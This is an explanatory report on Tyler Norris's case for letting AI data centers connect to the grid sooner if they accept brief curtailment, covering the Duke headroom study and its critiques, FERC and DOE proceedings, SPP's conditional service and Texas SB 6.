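# Tyler Norris's case for flexible data centers and US policy on connecting AI computing to the grid

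## Norris's argument: accept brief curtailment, connect sooner

An electricity grid has to meet demand at every moment, so engineers size power plants and lines for the hours of highest demand. Those few hours come during heat waves and cold snaps, and some of the most extreme peaks occur less than once a year. Much of the equipment is idle the rest of the time. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Load Growth* that average demand across 22 large US power systems was about 53% of peak demand.

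Data centers for artificial intelligence are very large electricity customers, or large loads, and some request 500 megawatts (MW) or more at a single site. Such customers usually want firm service, which means the utility plans to meet their full demand even at the peak. Planners therefore test whether the grid could supply the new customer's full demand in the worst conditions they study, often with an important line or generator out of service. If any equipment would overload, the customer waits for network upgrades, such as transformers, heavier wires, circuit breakers and sometimes whole new lines. Some utilities have quoted waits of seven to ten years, and in 2024 a transformer alone took two to five years to arrive. The whole process of studies, contracts and construction is called interconnection.

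Authority over connecting data centers to the grid is split between federal and state regulators. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, while state commissions regulate retail service, the terms on which utilities sell power to final customers such as data centers. In much of the country, a regional grid operator runs the transmission system and the power market under FERC's rules. The largest, PJM, covers 13 states and Washington, D.C. Most of Texas lies outside FERC's transmission jurisdiction because its grid, run by the operator ERCOT, sits within one state and has only limited ties to neighboring grids.

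Tyler Norris worked at the Department of Energy (DOE), S&P Global and the power producer Cypress Creek Renewables before starting a doctorate at Duke University, where he led the study quoted above. The study is the most downloaded paper in the history of Duke's Nicholas Institute, according to Duke Today's *Climate Pathfinder*. In November 2025 he joined Google's advanced energy team as "head of market innovation," according to Heatmap's *Google Is Cornering the Market on Energy Wonks*. The study (February 2025) and his testimony to the House of Representatives (March 2025) predate that job. His New York Times essay came out on November 4, 2025, the month he started, with a byline that listed his Duke fellowship.

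### The steps of the argument

Norris's argument starts with unused capacity. He told Latitude Media in early 2025 that more than 30% of the power system goes unused in 90% of hours. A new customer that draws power in those hours and cuts back in the rest would use existing plants and lines and spread their cost over more sales.

Norris argues that AI data centers can reduce the power they draw from the grid. Operators can pause or postpone model training and move some work to another region where power is plentiful. Cooling takes 30% to 40% of a data center's energy, but cooling systems need less power on freezing mornings, when some southeastern grids are under the most strain. A site can also keep every server running by switching to batteries or its own generators. All of this counts as curtailment because the grid operator sees only the power the site draws from the grid.

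Trials so far partly support this claim. Knowledge Problem's *Data Centers, Flexibility, and the Architecture of the Grid* describes a March 2026 demonstration in London in which a cluster of 96 AI chips answered 22 live requests over five days and cut its power by 30% in under 40 seconds. Khanal, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Shift or curtail?*, cite field experiments that cut power use by 10% to 40% for hours. Answering users' requests is harder to postpone than training, and the Duke authors quote an estimate that it takes 60% of a model's energy, compared with 30% for training. Cutting power by a third with software alone looks realistic at some sites, but cutting it to zero requires either stopping work or owning backup power.

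Planners also have to count on the curtailment before they approve the connection. This differs from ordinary demand response, which pays factories and other customers to use less power at peak times. Most of those customers connected as firm loads and volunteered later, so the utility had already built for their full demand. Norris wants planners to study the load as flexible from the start. Knowledge Problem argues that this requires an obligation defined in law, metered, and enforced by contract. Otherwise, the promised reduction might not come in the worst hour of the year.

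If a new customer reliably promises to cut its demand when the grid is strained, planners no longer need to test the grid's worst hour with the new load at full draw. Fewer upgrades then have to come first, so the customer can connect earlier. FERC has long allowed power plants a similar trade. Under Energy Resource Interconnection Service, which dates from FERC's Order 2003, a plant can connect faster and more cheaply if it forgoes payment for guaranteed capacity and accepts a higher risk of curtailment.

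Norris told Latitude Media that data centers could accept curtailment only until the upgrades for firm service are complete. A data center might lease batteries until then, he said, and pass them on to the next site afterward. Meanwhile, utilities would build the lines and plants that take a decade.

### What the Duke study calculated

The study covers 22 balancing authorities, the bodies that keep supply and demand level within an area, which together account for about 95% of US peak load. For each one Norris and colleagues took hourly demand from 2016 through 2024 and found the highest summer peak and the highest winter peak. They used these as ceilings, on the reasoning that planners had prepared to serve that much. Then they added a constant block of new load to every hour and trimmed it whenever the total would have broken through the ceiling. If D is existing demand in an hour, L the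 new load and P the ceiling for the season, the cut in that hour is

max(0, D + L − P).

The curtailment rate is the sum of these cuts over a year, divided by the energy the new load would use at full power all year (8,760 hours × L). For each balancing authority the authors searched for the L at which this rate, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen limit. They call the result curtailment-enabled headroom. Added up across the country, in gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts), it comes to the following:

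| Curtailment rate | New load that fits | Hours a year with any curtailment | Average length of an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

The smallest of these figures equals about a tenth of the nation's peak demand. PJM has the most room for new load, 18 GW at the 0.5% curtailment rate.

A 100 MW data center running at full power all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), so curtailing 0.25% means giving up 2,190 MWh. It could do this by disconnecting from the grid completely for about 22 hours, or by cutting its draw by an average of about 26% over 85 hours. The study's pattern is closer to the second, but the new load keeps at least half its power in only 73 of the 85 hours, with deeper cuts in the other dozen or so.

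### Where the estimate is weak

Norris and colleagues call their result a first-order estimate and warn against reading it as the amount of load the country could connect. They also state that the United States cannot meet its near- and medium-term demand without new peaking plants or grid expansion. They claim only that flexible loads can use the grid's existing spare capacity sooner and lower the cost of what still has to be built.

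The calculation leaves out the transmission network, so a data center could stay under the regional peak and still overload the line that feeds it. When Latitude Media pressed him on this, Norris guessed that network limits would reduce the headroom by something like 10%, and called the figure very rough. It is probably too low, since later work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, found that transmission bottlenecks reduce headroom substantially. The study also leaves out how long power plants take to start and how fast they can change output.

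A more basic problem is that the Duke study uses each region's past peak demand as its ceiling. A region that met that peak in some year since 2016 may not have enough plants to meet it today, or at the end of the decade, because plants retire and other customers' demand grows. PJM projects that its capacity surplus will turn into a deficit of nearly 27 GW by 2035, according to the University of Chicago. Norris and his coauthors reply that they may have understated the headroom, because every system holds a reserve above its past peaks. That is a fair answer where the reserve is comfortable, but the reserve exists to cover breakdowns and unexpected weather, and a region short of capacity can't spare it for new customers. They also concede that as wind and solar grow, the hours with the greatest risk of shortage shift away from the hours of highest demand, which are the only ones their method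 examines.

Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026), two of whom work at EPRI, tested the estimate more fully in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*. Their hourly model of 16 US regions dispatches plants, storage and transmission between regions. They kept the fleet at its 2024 size and added 10 to 150 GW of constant new load wherever it would need the least curtailment. Their results for annual energy nearly match Duke's. They found that 100 GW of new load would forgo 0.5% of its energy over an average of 146 hours. The Duke study's figures at the same curtailment rate were 98 GW and 177 hours.

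They also show that with 50 GW of new load, 14 of the 16 regions need a cut of more than 90% in at least one hour of the year. The Duke formula implies cuts this deep, because in the hour that set the ceiling, D equals P and the entire new load has to come off. Such hours are rare (two a year on average at 50 GW), but a site has to buy enough backup for its deepest cut. To keep computing, a data center therefore needs batteries or generators for nearly its whole demand, and its operator may end up in the same queue for scarce equipment that it hoped to avoid.

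Location matters as much. Developers have announced about 13 GW of new data center load for 2030 in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, but the model would place less than 4 GW in the region. If existing power plants served the announced load, it would face curtailment in more than 550 hours a year. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the figure of roughly 100 GW, which an industry alliance including Google and NVIDIA now uses, is about twice what their idealized cases support. That conclusion depends on a judgment about how much curtailment is practical, since their own model does fit 100 GW with the curtailment given earlier. They describe their results as upper bounds, but one assumption lowers the estimates. The model gives every region exactly the reserve it needs in 2024, so it leaves out any real surplus.

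Khanal and colleagues modeled the cost of expanding PJM's system with data centers of differing flexibility. They found that curtailment is less valuable when there are realistic limits on how deep and long each event can be and how soon another can follow. In their model, most of the benefit in PJM came from moving computing between zones, which lowered system costs by 6% in 2028 and 19% in 2038. These results partly support Norris's argument, since flexibility remains valuable, but much of that value depends on companies being able to run the work elsewhere.

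### Six real sites in PJM

None of these models can show whether a particular data center would connect sooner. Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues tried to answer that question in *Flexible Data Centers* (2025), using a utility's network data. The team came from Camus and encoord, which sell grid software, and from Princeton University's ZERO Lab. Google paid for the research and reviewed the analysis before publication in December 2025. The team did the modeling that summer and early fall, before Norris joined Google.

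The researchers placed a hypothetical 500 MW data center at each of six real locations in one PJM utility's territory, one at a time, and simulated every hour of a year. Two sites had enough transmission for the full load. The other four had room for 154 to 326 MW of firm service, and transmission limits would have forced cuts to the rest for 7 to 35 hours a year. Generation shortages across PJM added about 32 hours, in two or three events that could last about 16 hours each. Grid power was available for more than 99% of the year. At the most constrained site, the deepest transmission cut was 281 MW, and the cheapest way to handle curtailment was to combine about 155 MW of four-hour batteries, 48 MW of on-site gas generation and a reduction in computing of up to 25%.

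The authors report that, on these terms, a site could reach full operation in about two years, three to five years sooner than by the usual route. That three-to-five-year difference comes mostly from the assumed timelines: two years to build a site and give it ordinary service, five to seven years for major transmission upgrades, and about five for new generation. The simulation is good evidence that the cuts would be short at these six places, but much weaker evidence that a utility would connect a data center in two years.

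Besides being flexible, every site had to bring its own capacity for the firm part of its demand, through contracts with new power projects or plants on site, because the team assumed that PJM has no generation to spare. At one location this meant a 202 MW gas plant. In the team's model of the whole region, each gigawatt of new data center demand adds $764 million a year to supply costs, and making a fifth of the load curtailable removes $78 million of that, about a tenth. The data center's own payments for capacity and energy cover most of the rest.

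A developer might still gladly accept curtailment. The extra equipment and contracts cost $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion per site over their life, while opening three to five years early brings in additional earnings with a present value of $2.3 billion to $5.5 billion, if each megawatt earns $8 million a year in revenue. That gap explains why data center companies might accept curtailment in exchange for a faster connection, even though ordinary demand response payments never persuaded them to. The main results assume each site is the only new one, so they give little indication of how many such sites one network could hold.

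### What Norris asked of policymakers

Norris made this case to a House energy subcommittee on March 5, 2025, alongside executives from PJM and the utility group Southern Company. In his written statement, *Congressional Testimony of Tyler H. Norris of Duke University* (2025), he presented flexibility as a way to gain time and conserve capital, and said it required "more methodical up-front planning" but no new technology. He compared the headroom at the 0.5% curtailment rate to four or five projects the size of Project Stargate, the AI data center venture announced that January.

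Several of his requests concerned power supply. He wanted FERC and other policymakers to encourage grid operators to be less restrictive in applying the faster connection service for power plants, to let new plants share existing plants' unused grid rights, and to replace open-ended upgrade bills with an entry fee known in advance. He urged Congress to keep federal policy stable for slow, expensive projects such as advanced nuclear plants, and warned that building too much gas power too quickly could drive investors away from such projects.

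Eight months later he addressed the general public in the New York Times essay, which also ran as The Salt Lake Tribune's *A simple fix to America’s soaring electricity prices* (2025). He asks the largest power users to draw a little less power during the hours when the grid is most strained, and grid planners to accommodate customers who agree. Companies whose services cannot pause could instead pay households and businesses to shift their electricity use. He cites Google's contracts in Indiana, Tennessee and Arkansas as examples, and welcomes DOE's October 2025 proposal that FERC speed up connections for loads that accept curtailment. He writes that none of this requires new legislation.

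In the essay, he says data centers would need to curtail for 0.25% of the time, or about 22 hours a year. That figure is the equivalent time fully off, from the worked example; the study counts 85 hours with some curtailment. He also writes that the country could take on more data centers this way without burdening household customers. The Duke study doesn't model prices, so it can't support that claim by itself. Johnson and colleagues do model them, and found that with the fleet frozen, adding up to 50 GW of new load barely changed the energy part of the wholesale price. It was 4% higher at 75 GW and 28% higher at 150 GW than it would be if companies could build new plants. Total system costs were still lower with the frozen fleet, not counting what data centers would spend on their own backup.

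## Faster connection as a voluntary trade: the DOE and FERC proceedings

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal for national rules on connecting large loads to the transmission system. Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act lets the secretary propose rules to FERC, which is independent of the department and has to consider the proposals but doesn't have to adopt them. The proposal (docket RM26-4) was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early step in which an agency collects comments before it drafts a rule. Wright wanted a final rule by April 30, 2026, according to Orrick's *FERC Grapples With Surging Reliability and Interconnection Demands From Data Centers* (2025).

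The proposal covered customers with demand above 20 MW, and one of its principles was close to the trade Norris recommends. According to FERC's summary, DOE asked whether large loads that "agree to be flexible and curtail usage" should get faster interconnection studies, how that would work, and whether 60 days would be enough to complete them. Data centers that share a site with a power plant could get the same treatment. DOE also asked whether large loads should pay the full cost of the upgrades they need, perhaps with credits over time.

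Curtailment is voluntary under a trade like this. Each company can compare the cost of curtailing with the value of opening earlier, and one that can't curtail can keep firm service and wait. Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, similarly tells developers that those who arrive ready to curtail will get power sooner. The weakness is that companies will accept the trade only where they expect curtailment to be rare or cheap, and the grid operator still has to find lines and power plants for everyone who declines.

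### Federal or state authority

Data centers usually buy electricity at retail, under state rules, but DOE wanted standard federal procedures and agreements for connecting them. In PJM, a data center now applies to the company that owns the nearby transmission lines, and each company has its own procedures. The objection to DOE's plan is that it would shift a state matter to the federal government.

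In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act*, issued to PJM on June 18, 2026, FERC concludes that it has exclusive authority over the study required when a utility needs transmission service to supply a new data center. PJM or the line owner does this study to determine whether the lines can carry the extra power and which upgrades to build. The cost of those upgrades goes into interstate transmission rates, which only FERC regulates. FERC bases its authority on the study's direct effect on those rates.

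That claim is narrower than the one DOE's proposal needed. States keep control over the terms of retail sales, who may sell to a data center, and the project's siting and construction. FERC also declined to decide how far its authority extends over other parts of connecting a large load.

This caution limits what FERC can deliver. The customer in its order is usually the local utility, which takes transmission service on the data center's behalf, though some states let large customers buy it directly. If the utility chooses a service that PJM can cut, its retail contract with the data center must still specify who curtails, when, and for what reward. State commissions regulate those terms, so FERC can require PJM to offer the trade but can't guarantee that a data center gets it. FERC also cited state jurisdiction in October 2026 when it rejected most of PJM's separate plan for compulsory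 curtailment (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

### Six orders in place of a national rule

On April 16, 2026, two weeks before Wright's deadline, FERC agreed that large loads required urgent reforms and said it would act. On June 18, instead of the rule Wright wanted, it issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction: PJM, MISO in the Midwest, SPP in the central states, and the operators for California, New York and New England.

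Each operator has a tariff, the document that sets its rates and terms of service. Section 206 of the Federal Power Act allows FERC to replace tariff terms that it finds unjust and unreasonable, but its findings in June were only preliminary. FERC gave the operators 60 days to justify or revise their tariffs and 30 days to report on whether there will be enough generation, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026). It strongly encouraged them to propose their own changes under section 205 instead, and offered to pause the cases for up to 90 days while they did. Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (2026) reports that Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act.

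This route lets each region write terms to suit its own network, but it doesn't cover the whole country. RMI, an energy research group, points out that the orders bind only the six regional operators, and FERC only encouraged other utilities to respond. Most of the Southeast has no regional operator, so utilities there face no deadline.

DOE had raised faster studies as a reward for agreeing to curtail, but FERC suggested that studies take no more than 60 to 90 days for all large loads, flexible or not. If every large load gets a fast study, a flexible load gains time only by needing fewer upgrades after the study. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts and not sharing a connection with a power plant, though PJM could propose another definition.

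In a related finding, FERC says PJM's study rules appear unreasonable because they don't account for some large loads' ability to limit how much power they draw, which could reduce or avoid the need for certain upgrades. FERC adds that studying such a load may require more information, since its demand changes with grid conditions.

### The three services for flexible loads

The order to PJM defines flexible loads as those "willing and able to limit their energy withdrawals" under certain conditions. Many companies and organizations had told FERC that such loads can adjust their demand quickly and verifiably. Others, including Microsoft, the utility National Grid and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had argued that planners could defer or shrink upgrades if they accounted for this flexibility.

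PJM's standard product is network service, which a utility uses to supply all the customers it serves. PJM also sells firm and non-firm service between specified points. FERC accepts all of these as reasonable choices for a flexible load, so the customer would remain free to ask for firm service. Its objection is that large loads use the grid to different extents, and PJM has no service designed for a data center that will stay below an agreed limit or stand aside when lines are full. Building for its full demand anyway could mean expensive upgrades that nobody needs. FERC therefore made a preliminary finding that the tariff appears unjust and unreasonable, and told PJM either to defend the omission or to propose a remedy. It named three services:

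| Service | Duration | What the customer can draw |
|---|---|---|
| Interim non-firm network service | Until the upgrades for full network service are complete | Its requested demand when the grid has room |
| Firm contract demand | Permanent | Up to a fixed number of megawatts, on a firm basis |
| Non-firm contract demand | Permanent | Up to a fixed number of megawatts when the grid has room |

Suppose a 500 MW data center wants to connect where the network can reliably carry only 300 MW more. With interim service, it could start before the network upgrades are finished, cutting back whenever the lines lacked capacity. With a firm contract for 300 MW, it might need no upgrades, but it would have to supply anything above 300 MW from its own equipment or do without. A non-firm contract for 500 MW would leave it permanently subject to curtailment.

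Interim service is the closest match to the temporary curtailment that Norris proposed. It could be valuable at sites like the four constrained ones that Brancucci and colleagues modeled in PJM, where transmission limits rarely forced cuts. But generation shortages also forced cuts at those sites, and interim service doesn't add generation. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that from data centers. FERC wrote that large loads appear to be arriving faster than new power plants, but the June order required only a report on that problem.

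A customer on any of the three services needs equipment that keeps its draw within the approved level. This may include a special protection scheme, an automatic system that acts when the grid reaches a preset condition. FERC was also concerned that PJM's tariff doesn't require certain safeguards for large loads in general, such as hourly demand forecasts, live data, limits on how fast demand can rise or fall, and a switch, which the customer would pay for, that lets PJM disconnect the site remotely. FERC wants these duties written into a service agreement because PJM might otherwise be unable to enforce them. Planners can be more confident about leaving out an upgrade when equipment enforces the limit automatically than when they rely on a company's promise to comply.

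The three services come from an earlier FERC case about co-located loads, which connect on the power plant's side of its link to the grid. FERC opened the case in February 2025. On December 18, 2025, it ruled that PJM's tariff was unjust and unreasonable, in part because the tariff had no service for co-located loads willing to limit their draw. FERC ordered PJM to create the three services and wrote, about the interim service, that "willingness to curtail would potentially allow them to obtain service more quickly." On June 18, 2026, the day of the six orders, FERC settled some of the rates and terms, rejected part of PJM's filing and required another filing.

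FERC has made a final finding on co-located loads and ordered PJM to act, although some of the tariff language is still unsettled. Its finding on all other flexible loads in PJM is preliminary. There is no evidence that Norris brought about either finding. FERC opened the co-location case in the same month that the Duke study appeared, and its June discussion of flexible loads cites neither him nor the study.

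### SPP's conditional service

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in 17 states from northern Texas to Montana, has gone further. In January 2026 FERC (2026) accepted SPP's new study processes for "high impact large loads," which are new or expanded commercial and industrial loads of at least 50 MW, or at least 10 MW if they connect at 69 kilovolts or below. SPP describes a 90-day study for large loads paired with new or planned generation. A companion process speeds up the connection of power plants that serve only such a load and are no more than two substations away from it.

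Applicants pay a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit for the study, plus another $200,000 if SPP needs a detailed simulation of how the site's electronics would affect the grid. The deposits are meant to discourage speculative requests. Once connected, a site has to send SPP live data, allow remote disconnection and change its demand by no more than 20 MW a minute unless SPP directs otherwise. At that rate, a 500 MW data center would need 25 minutes to go from full power to zero.

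On June 5, 2026, FERC approved SPP's Conditional High Impact Large Load Service, which puts the voluntary trade into practice. SPP normally requires a utility to have enough generation to serve its load and enough transmission to deliver it. The conditional service lets large loads use available transmission capacity before their generation or network upgrades are ready, but SPP can cut them off when lines are constrained or in an emergency, according to Utility Dive. Draft tariff language from SPP (2025) applied the conditional status to "the portion of a High Impact Large Load" that qualifies, so one site could combine firm and conditional service. SPP says on-site generation makes curtailment less likely.

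The service lasts at most seven years. According to FERC, the limit is meant to push customers to secure generation and finish the upgrades for firm service. That incentive makes sense for customers that control their own timetable, but a data center can't make a utility build a line faster, and some utilities elsewhere have quoted waits of more than seven years. FERC's summary of the service mentions no extension, and SPP's rules bar large loads from drawing power without appropriate transmission service. These terms imply that a data center without firm service after seven years would have to stop using the grid or find another service. It might use the Price Adaptive Load Service, which SPP is developing for large loads willing to curtail. SPP has not yet had to choose between switching off a working data center and relaxing the limit.

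It is also too early to say how much time the service saves. The 90 days cover study but not construction, and the service is only six months old. FERC did not treat SPP's work as complete, since it issued one of the June orders to SPP as well as to the other five operators.

### Who pays for the upgrades

Faster connections also raise the question of who pays if a utility builds lines for a data center that is never built. Consumer advocates and smaller utilities raised this concern in comments on DOE's proposal. FERC quotes the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, as warning that other transmission customers "could be left shouldering massive costs." The utility Buckeye attributed about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM to roughly 10 GW of demand growth, mostly from data centers, in Virginia utility Dominion's territory. The Ohio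 Consumers' Counsel, which represents residential customers, asked for public information on who is requesting connections and how the costs could reach customers' bills.

State rules only partly protect customers. The Kansas utility commission told FERC that its rate plan requires large loads to make minimum payments toward transmission, which protects Kansas retail customers from some of these costs. The plan can't protect them if planners build regional lines for data centers that never open.

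FERC's reply is a standard cost recovery agreement between PJM, the company that owns the lines and the utility taking service for the data center. If the data center uses less service than planned, or never opens, the utility would still owe a minimum contribution, based on the megawatts of service requested and backed by financial security. Line owners would credit the payments against the costs they recover from other customers. PJM would also have to publish the upgrades that large loads require, with estimated costs, in one searchable place so that state regulators can assign those costs to the right retail customers.

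This addresses the cost of data centers that never open more than the cost of those that open as planned. When a utility adds a data center to the load it already serves, the upgrades often go through local planning, and PJM spreads their cost across the line owner's zone. FERC said it did not intend to change existing regional cost-sharing methods, so it did not adopt DOE's suggestion that data centers pay the full cost of upgrades. Other customers may still pay for part of an upgrade built for a data center.

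PJM bases its charge for ordinary network service on a customer's demand when the zone reaches its peak. A flexible data center that cuts its demand in that hour could use the lines for the rest of the year while adding little to its utility's bill. A contract for a fixed number of megawatts would address this better if the charge were based on the contracted amount. FERC says it wants charges for the new services to align with the benefits customers receive.

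DOE returned to the cost question in a rare filing at FERC in October 2026. It urged PJM to track whether projects open, shrink or fall through, so that the costs of new generation can go to the customers responsible. Howland (2026) reported on the filing in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*.

### The November 2026 filings

All six operators filed proposed tariff changes under section 205 between November 13 and 19, 2026, according to Gayed's *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (2026). A memo by the law firm Day Pitney shows that New York's operator had told FERC in July that it was aiming for March 2027.

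Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review. Studying them together makes sense in a region short of generation, because a new plant near a data center can remove the need for some lines. But a year is at least four times the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested for studying a load. If flexible loads have to go through the same review, a data center ready to curtail could spend most of that year waiting to learn which upgrades it can avoid.

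Other operators focused on load flexibility, rules for customers who bring their own generating capacity, and cost transparency. They were further behind on flexibility than SPP or PJM. According to *Large Load Reform*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, only a handful of operators had made meaningful use of services for loads that accept interruptions.

According to RMI's timetable, other parties have until about December 15, 2026, to respond to the filings. FERC can then accept the operators' changes or continue toward setting its own terms. Until FERC approves new terms for PJM, data centers there that don't share a connection with a power plant can't use the three new services.

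## Curtailment as a duty: Texas SB 6 and PJM's plans

Norris treats curtailment as something a data center offers in exchange for connecting sooner. Texas lawmakers and PJM's board have instead argued that new large loads should accept curtailment as a condition of service, even if they don't connect any sooner.

### The case for a duty

When generation falls far short of demand, the grid operator orders load shed, in which utilities cut off some customers to prevent a wider blackout. They usually switch off neighborhood circuits in turn. A data center connected directly to high-voltage lines isn't on those circuits, so it could keep running while nearby homes lose power. That would be hard to defend if the data center's own demand helped cause the shortage, especially since many data centers have backup generators and most homes don't.

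A voluntary trade doesn't protect the grid from companies that decline it, because they still add their full demand in the hour of the year when the grid is most strained. If new power plants aren't running by then, every customer shares the risk of an outage. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) for the Texas legislature cites an ERCOT estimate of 130 to 150 GW of additional demand by 2030, compared with a 2024 peak of 86 GW. Developers probably won't build much of what that estimate counts, but even a fraction could exceed new supply.

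The other half of the case concerns cost. PJM holds auctions for capacity, which is a commitment by power plants and other resources to be available when needed. New data center demand raises the auction price for existing customers too. According to *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), the auction for 2028/29 ended at the price cap of $325 per megawatt-day and 6,831 MW short of PJM's reliability requirement. A simulation without the cap produced a price of about $555. Only 525 MW of the capacity that cleared came from new plants or upgrades to existing ones. In an August 2026 letter to state legislators, PJM (2026) argued that existing customers shouldn't pay higher capacity costs caused by new large loads that bring no supply.

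The argument does less to justify imposing the duty only on new loads. A data center that opened in 2020 strains the grid in a peak hour as much as an identical one that opens in 2027. Supporters can reply that planners had already arranged supply for the older one, but that reply gets weaker as old plants retire.

### What SB 6 requires

Texas Senate Bill 6 passed the state Senate 31 to 0 and the House 103 to 25 in May 2025, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June. Senator Phil King, who wrote the bill, said it "may become the model for the rest of the country," according to The Texas Tribune's *Bill that gives Texas increased oversight of largest energy users* (2025). The enrolled text, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, creates two kinds of mandatory curtailment and a separate paid service.

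The broadest duty concerns load shed. Before a new customer connects at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, its utility must have a protocol and any equipment needed to curtail that customer during load shed. The law exempts critical industrial loads and critical natural gas facilities but sets no minimum size for this duty. The law firm Butler Snow reads it as covering all other new loads at transmission voltage, so a 30 MW data center could fall under it.

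The utility must confer with the customer, where feasible, to coordinate the cut. The provision does not require utilities to disconnect data centers before households. The Senate Research Center describes the aim as making large loads "share the load shed obligation," which protects households less than cutting large loads first would.

SB 6's rules on backup generators apply to new or expanded connections where the site's total load would exceed 75 MW, a threshold the Public Utility Commission of Texas can lower. Such a site must disclose its backup generators if they can't export power to the grid and can serve at least half of the site's demand. ERCOT can warn these customers before or during an energy emergency, at a threshold it sets. Once it has used all its available market services, except those that respond to changes in grid frequency, it can have the utility order the site to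 run its generators or curtail. This order can come before load shed.

These orders don't override emissions limits, so a site that has used up the generator hours in its air permit would have to curtail. Oddly, the definition makes a site with backup for 60% of its demand subject to the orders but exempts a less prepared site with backup for 40%, though the exempt site can still lose power during load shedding.

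The bill provides no payment for either compulsory cut. For the paid service, ERCOT must buy demand reductions competitively from loads of at least 75 MW, for use when it expects an emergency. ERCOT must give at least 24 hours' notice, and the load must stay curtailed until the emergency ends or the load can safely return. A load that already cuts its demand when wholesale prices rise, or that sells ERCOT another reliability service, can't take part. This keeps ERCOT from paying for reductions it would have received anyway. A company can decline to sell this service but must still follow the compulsory rules.

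### Data centers beside existing power plants

A data center that takes power directly from an existing plant can leave less for everyone else. SB 6 therefore requires the owner of any plant registered as a stand-alone generator as of September 1, 2025 to notify ERCOT before a new large load connects this way. Once ERCOT receives the necessary information, it has 120 days to study the effects. The commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, deny it or impose conditions. If it misses that deadline, the arrangement counts as approved.

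The conditions must ensure that, when ERCOT calls on the plant before an expected emergency, it makes available at least as much dispatchable capacity as it did before it supplied the data center. For example, if a 500 MW gas plant that made all its capacity available to the grid started supplying a 200 MW data center, it would still have to make all 500 MW available when ERCOT called, and the data center would have to use another source or curtail. The commission can also require the data center to cut its load, and can protect other customers from paying for lines that the arrangement leaves underused. It must review open-ended conditions at least every five years.

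The law exempts plants whose original registration included a co-located large load. It also exempts plants in which the data center customer's parent company held a majority interest on January 1, 2025.

### The implementing rules

The Texas commission opened five projects to implement the law, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. It has adopted the rule on data centers beside existing power plants. The rule sets the criteria for ERCOT's study and the procedures for meeting the 120-day and 60-day deadlines, according to a notice from the Texas Secretary of State published in April 2026. A rule on load forecasting took effect on March 1, 2026, according to the Compute Law Blog. Its threshold is 10 MW, so planners can count many sites too small for the 75 MW connection standards.

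The main connection rule has taken longer. On March 12, 2026, the commission voted to publish a draft that would impose large financial and disclosure obligations on data centers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. If a company withdrew or missed its milestones, the utility would keep enough of the company's security deposit to cover its own costs, plus 80% of the remainder, according to another summary on Mondaq. Lloyd Gosselink's *Now What?* projected a final rule by July 2026. The terms may have changed since the draft.

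These rules mainly address speculative projects and the cost of lines that go unused. They don't reward a data center for being easier to curtail.

### Whether Texas offers speed in return

SB 6 doesn't give a curtailable load an earlier study or a larger connection. It couldn't easily base either advantage on the load-shed duty, because nearly every new load at transmission voltage has that duty.

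On June 18, 2026, the Texas commission also tried to speed up connections by approving a process in which ERCOT studies loads of 75 MW or more in batches. Officials told Utility Dive that the old process, which evaluated projects one by one, had become "lengthy and repetitive." The requests in ERCOT's queue add up to more than five times its record peak demand, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). ERCOT expected to classify projects in the first group, Batch Zero, in August 2026 and to finish a transmission plan for the whole group more than a year later, in fall 2027.

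A data center could also register as a controllable load resource, a status for loads that ERCOT's dispatch software can adjust every five minutes, much as it adjusts power plants. The customer submits the highest price it will pay for power, and the software lowers the customer's demand when the local price rises above that bid. A congested line raises the local price, so the software can reduce the load on that line without waiting for an emergency.

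This could allow a data center to connect more megawatts. Suppose the local lines can carry only 120 MW of a 200 MW site's demand in their worst hours. If ERCOT's study assumed the dispatch software would hold the site to 120 MW in those hours, ERCOT could approve all 200 MW before anyone built a new line. If the study assumed full demand, the status wouldn't help the site connect sooner or with more megawatts. SB 6 doesn't specify which assumption ERCOT should use, so any gain in speed has to come from ERCOT's planning rules.

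### A 200 MW data center on a peak day and in an emergency

A hypothetical 200 MW data center connects at transmission voltage in 2027. It isn't co-located with a power plant, has 120 MW of generators that don't export to the grid, and hasn't sold ERCOT any demand reduction.

If demand reaches a record on a hot August afternoon but ERCOT has enough generation, SB 6 doesn't require the data center to do anything, and it can draw its full 200 MW. It may still choose to cut back because power is expensive, or because Texas bases transmission charges on demand during the system's peak in each of four summer months. SB 6 requires the commission to review that method and amend its rules by the end of 2026. If the site is a controllable load resource, ERCOT's software will reduce the site's demand whenever the price of power exceeds the site's bid.

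The emergency begins on a freezing morning when several power plants fail. ERCOT warns large loads with backup generators, uses up its market services and then has the utility issue the order. The data center starts its generators, and its draw from the grid falls from 200 MW to 80 MW while its servers keep running.

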